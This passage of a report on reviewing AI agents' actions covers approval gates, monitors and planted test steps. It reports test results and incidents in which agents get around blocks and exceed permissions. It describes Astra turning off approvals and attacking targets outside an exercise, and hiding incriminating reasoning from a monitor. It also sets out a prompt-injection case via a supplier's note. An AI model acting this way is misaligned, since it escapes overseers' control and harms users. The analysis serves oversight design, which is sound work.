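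### The developer's tests of asking

The same card includes scores for how reliably models ask for confirmation when operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages, which might suggest that a principal could rely on the agent to ask.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harder test with a less reassuring result. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions that tell the agent when it must get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

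| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the kinds tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

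The written policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths, although the PocketOS agent also had written rules and broke them. The policy did not reduce Astra's disclosures, perhaps because an agent that doesn't recognise information as sensitive has no reason to ask before sending it. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorized payments doesn't measure how often it makes them in ordinary use. But Sol's 7.4% rate shows that its earlier score of 0.98 was weak evidence of how it would handle harder cases.

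OpenAI also tested how agents respond when they are blocked. In one test, each run began just after a second model had blocked an action as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the software the agent was using, such as a denial of access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

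To estimate how the models behave in more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks its own staff had given to coding agents. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failed code checks. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions, so the helper would not have to ask before acting either.

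The monitor judged the agents partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed more cases. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the drop in flags was about as large when OpenAI excluded those runs.

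OpenAI designed, ran and scored these tests of its own models. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks, and criticises Anthropic for doing the same. It also judges that Sol was much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at resisting malicious instructions and avoiding destructive actions.

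A test by the UK's AI Security Institute produced the clearest case of an agent asking for permission and then not waiting for the user's answer. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, 60 of 499 runs included an attack outside the exercise. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, two of 500 did. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be, so it might behave differently with real targets.

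### How much the questions are worth

The best argument for relying on the agent to stop and ask is that the newest models sometimes do so almost exactly when they should. In the reservation tests, they carried out nearly all clear requests and never acted when the search results showed a second record or included it in a count. A human reviewer checking every cancellation would struggle to match that and would cost far more. But when the search results left out the second record, the same models cancelled almost every time, because nothing in the results gave them a reason to ask.

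How much this matters depends on the share of wrong steps the agent asks about. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, ten of which are wrong and would each lose 20,000. The reviewer has the same costs and error rates as in the earlier examples, so she catches 70% of the wrong steps she sees. The agent asks about 5% of good steps.

| Arrangement | Steps the reviewer sees | Wrong steps stopped, on average | Net saving |
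|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer checks every step | 1,000 | 7 | 80,100 |
| The agent asks about 80% of wrong steps | 58 | 5.6 | 108,600 |
| The agent asks about 20% of wrong steps | 52 | 1.4 | 24,900 |

An agent that asks about most of its mistakes saves more than a full review, because the reviewer sees few harmless steps. If each wrong step could lose more than about 40,000, checking every step would be better even with this agent. An agent that asks about only a fifth of its mistakes sends the reviewer almost as many questions, so the principal can't tell the two agents apart by counting questions. They differ in how many wrong steps they take without asking, so the principal still has to sample the unreviewed steps.

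## Carrying out the review and checking that it works

The reviewer in the earlier examples caught 70% of the wrong steps she saw, but that figure was invented. The 1,053 people Anthropic tested in 2026 caught 13.6%. In the examples, review was never the best choice when the catch rate was below about 30%, however large the possible loss. A principal therefore has to design the review carefully and then measure how well it works.

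### A person who watches every action

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an AI agent could learn a task without causing any catastrophes if a person blocked its worst actions. The agents played three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. One of the researchers watched every frame for about four and a half hours and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. A program trained on those decisions then took over the blocking.

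In Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe, as did shooting the agent's own defences in Space Invaders. The agents learned to play both games well with no catastrophes. In Road Runner, the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level. The program reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the places in the blocker's training examples, and waited for the coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to what it had been with no blocker. A principal who trains a program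 on past approvals runs the same risk, because an agent may propose steps that no reviewer has seen.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising agents for catastrophes without blocking them, which is close to judging by results. The penalties made catastrophes far less common than with no oversight, but did not eliminate them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent forgetting about the penalty as it kept learning, so that it had to cause another catastrophe to learn about it again.

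The biggest obstacle was labour. The time a person spends is

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*,

where *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the program needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, *ρ* rose to around 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, the same job would have taken about 110 days without a break. The better an agent gets, the longer someone has to watch it to see a mistake.

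Later methods use human interventions more efficiently, but according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training systems that act in the physical world, most still rely on a person to monitor the system and decide when to step in.

### Approval fatigue

A person asked about only some steps has less to watch, but may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that the figure had reached 97%.

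A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will accept 97% of them. To find out what users would do with a harmful request, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

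The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic sells the program it was comparing them with. People who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so people seem to read requests that are worth reading.

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents did. Their software warns clinicians about potentially dangerous prescriptions, and clinicians can override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, which reported average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%. Many overrides were justified. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug interactions. But all five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate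 overrides to more adverse drug effects.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, another review, points out that clinicians who tire of one type of alert may also respond less to other types. If the same is true of people who review agents, requests to approve trivial file edits could make them less careful when approving payments.

### A program as the reviewer

In the experiment with the paid testers, Anthropic's program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having them check everything the program let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the program's.

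Anthropic explains that the program works in stages. Fixed rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits within the project, which version history can usually undo. A language model then quickly checks everything else, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again more carefully.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut that to 0.4%. But the second look also let through more harmful actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

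In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic concedes that using the program in place of someone who carefully checks every action is arguably a step backwards. It made the program the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

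Another objection is that users may have little say over a program that reviews on their behalf. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticises commercial agents for tending to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and for not always letting users control it.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A program can decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a person. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation". In a test with 120 wrong steps, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six.

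Blocking every unknown case is safe but can stop legitimate tasks. When the monitor received only part of the agent's records, blocking unknown cases reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

Coding agents already use a simpler kind of referral. When Anthropic's program blocks an action, Claude Code first looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it must stop and ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its permitted area. If the second agent refuses, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

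Referral can't help when a program approves a harmful step without any sign of doubt, as the monitor did seven times. Steps in the categories that the principal always holds for review should therefore go to a person, whatever the program concludes. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting steps by fixed rules, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model that reads it.

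### What the reviewer sees

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell from a request that it is harmful. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and recipient are correct, and the file name looks harmless. The reviewer can see the problem only by finding out how the agent made the file.

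The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of the four to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong steps stopped | Good steps blocked | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the command as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
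| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as with the log, arranged to show what the step would do | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, that difference could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 wrong steps whether they had the log or the better arrangement.

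Far fewer than half of an ordinary agent's steps are wrong, and when wrong steps are rare, extra caution blocks more good steps for each wrong one it stops. Suppose ten steps in 1,000 are wrong and the rates in the table still hold. Replacing the short description with the best display would stop about three more wrong steps, but it would also block about 58 more good ones and take the reviewer another 4.7 hours. Even without counting her time, this is worthwhile only if a wrong step does at least 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is likely for irreversible steps but unlikely for most others.

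Requests for approval often leave out even a command's basic effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

Sources disagree on whether the reviewer should see the agent's reasons. AWS recommends including the agent's chain of reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its program judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade the program to approve it. In tests, the program did worse when it saw explanations and tool results. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) offers a reasonable compromise for human reviewers. The system should generate the request from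 the command itself and put the agent's explanation in a separate area marked as untrusted. The paper doesn't test this on people, so it isn't clear how much reviewers would heed the label.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the request should also include whether anyone can undo the step. If a request to delete volume 12 showed that no restore of that volume had ever succeeded, the reviewer would have good reason to stop.

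### Waiting for an answer

Without a time limit, an agent could wait for days because one reviewer is on holiday. The right limit depends on the step. If it is noon and an offer expires at five o'clock, the principal could give the first reviewer two hours and a second reviewer another two, which leaves an hour to sign.

AWS recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the step, for when nobody answers in time. Blocking makes sense for most irreversible steps because the agent can propose a blocked step again, but nobody can undo a completed one. The principal has to list emergency exceptions in advance, because nobody will be available to make them at the time.

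Stopping halfway through a task can also cause harm. When no user is present to answer, Anthropic's system ends the agent's process after repeated blocks. If the agent was arranging a trip, the fallback should cancel the earlier bookings, or at least notify someone who can.

### Approving one exact action

An approval is useful only if it covers the action the agent takes. European payment rules contain a good model for this, which Kodathala and colleagues propose adapting for agents. When someone approves a remote payment with a code, the code is valid only for the amount and payee that the person saw.

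For an agent, this requires a *gate*, a mechanism outside the agent that holds a step until a reviewer approves it. The gate stores the complete command, shows the reviewer what that command would do, and carries out only the stored version. If the reviewer approves a payment of 900 to one account and the agent then changes the account number, the changed payment needs a new approval. Each approval should also expire after a set time and work only once, so that the agent can't use it to pay the 900 twice.

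Even the exact command can become wrong if the situation changes. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of an empty storage volume on Monday and the agent deletes it on Thursday, after a colleague has started using it. Approvals that expire quickly reduce this risk. For a serious step like this, the gate should also check that the volume is still empty just before the agent deletes it.

Many systems let users approve a whole type of action in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Standing approvals save reviewers from seeing the same harmless request repeatedly, but people tend to make them too broad. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically, and Anthropic found that many of these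 rules would allow almost any command.

AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of request, and making the approval revocable. High-risk steps should either be ineligible for standing approval or need regular reconfirmation. For example, a principal could allow an agent to pay one supplier up to 200 a month, but shouldn't give it a general approval to make payments.

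### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much people check agents' work outside experiments. It analyzes 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent, as well as whole sessions in Claude Code.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

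If roughly 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, reviewing every irreversible step may be practical. An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a week would take about 80 such steps. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median review time with the best display was 33 seconds. At that rate, a person could review the 80 steps in about 44 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 calls would take about 92 hours.

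In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That would explain why both figures rise, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust, and the same could be true of switching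 approval off.

The study has several other limits:

- Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the classifications, and for privacy reasons staff could not read the underlying data. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper limits.
- Claude judged each tool call in isolation. It could not follow a sequence like the one with the auditor's file, and might not have known whether anyone had a copy of deleted data.
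- Some of the actions may have been simulated or part of safety tests.
- The sample gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering.

The 73% also covers all tool calls, so it says little about how often a person checked the irreversible ones.

### When to interrupt

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It argues that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. This kind of oversight works well for long tasks whose steps can be undone. If an agent starts a 45-minute rewrite of a program in the wrong way, a user who checks on it every ten minutes can stop it before it wastes much time, without slowing down an agent that is doing well.

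Interruption would almost certainly not have saved PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds, so someone who looked at the screen every ten minutes would have had a 1.5% chance of looking while it ran, and stopping the agent by then might not have stopped the deletion. A principal can combine the two methods by letting people interrupt ordinary work while a gate holds the irreversible steps.

### Planting wrong steps

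The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to give reviewers steps that are known to be wrong, as Anthropic did with its testers. Waiting for real mistakes takes too long. If one step in a hundred is wrong, reviewers have to check about 5,000 steps to see 50 wrong ones, and the principal may never learn about the wrong ones they approved.

Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted steps. Their true catch rate is then probably between 56% and 81%, which is precise enough to tell whether it is closer to 70% or to 13.6%. If they caught 140 of 200, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

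The gate must block a planted step even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers can know that such tests take place, but not when. Planted steps should be rare, because people who expect half of the requests to be harmful, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, are probably more alert than usual. Some planted steps should come at the end of a long session, when Anthropic's testers did worst.

If a program does the reviewing, the principal should test it on kinds of mistakes that its developers have not seen. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which withheld one set of artificial attacks while Anthropic used another to improve its program. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the program missed fell from 12% to 7%.

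### False stops, delays and restoration drills

Reviewers can achieve a high catch rate by blocking almost everything, so the principal also has to count false stops. A second person can check a sample of the blocked steps without knowing the first reviewer's reasons. Suppose reviewers block 40 steps out of 1,000 and the second person finds that 30 of the 40 were fine. If about 990 of the 1,000 steps were good, the false-stop rate is 30 out of 990, or about 3%.

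AWS recommends recording when each request was sent and answered, and by whom. The principal should look at the slowest requests and those that timed out, because the average delay can hide a serious problem. If nine requests out of ten are answered within five minutes and the tenth waits until the next morning, most of the harm comes from the tenth.

Reviewers may also approve a step because they believe someone can undo it. A restoration drill tests this belief. Without warning, somebody picks a recent backup, restores it to a test system, and records how long the restoration takes and how much data is missing. The people who would restore the data in an emergency should carry out the drill, without using the agent's login. At PocketOS, a drill that assumed the loss of the whole volume would have shown that the newest copy the company could reach was three months old.

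### A record of near misses

A near miss is a wrong step that almost did harm. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes an attempt to change a live database. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but Anthropic's program stopped it.

Each entry should state what the agent proposed, what would have happened, and what prevented it. The last point matters because some near misses end well only by luck. When the OpenAI model tried to end every process it could on a computing cluster, the command happened to time out. That case calls for a new control, whereas an existing control stopped the upload. The principal can turn both into planted steps for the next test.

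Reported near misses may rise because people have started reporting a larger share of them, which is an improvement, rather than because the agents are getting worse. If a manager rewards staff for a low number, they will probably report fewer near misses, however the agents behave.

### How common failures show

Four failures leave traces that a principal can look for in the records and then confirm with a test.

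| Failure | How it shows in the records | A test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine approval: the reviewer accepts without reading | Almost every request gets approval, and complicated ones take no longer than simple ones | Plant wrong steps early and late in a session and compare the catch rates |
| Split steps: each part looks harmless | Many steps just under a limit, or a series of steps that use the same file or recipient | Divide one forbidden payment into ten permitted ones on a test system |
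| Stale approval: the action or the situation has changed | A long gap between approval and action, or details that differ from those the reviewer saw | Change the recipient after approval and see whether the gate asks again |
| Missing context: the reviewer can't see why the step is wrong | Reviewers approve steps that a colleague with the full log would refuse | Show the same planted steps to two groups, one with the log and one without |

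The records alone can be misleading. A reviewer who approves 50 requests in two minutes may not be reading them, or may be looking at 50 identical order confirmations that never needed her approval. The principal has to change how she reviews if she misses the planted steps, and should stop sending her the requests if they are harmless.
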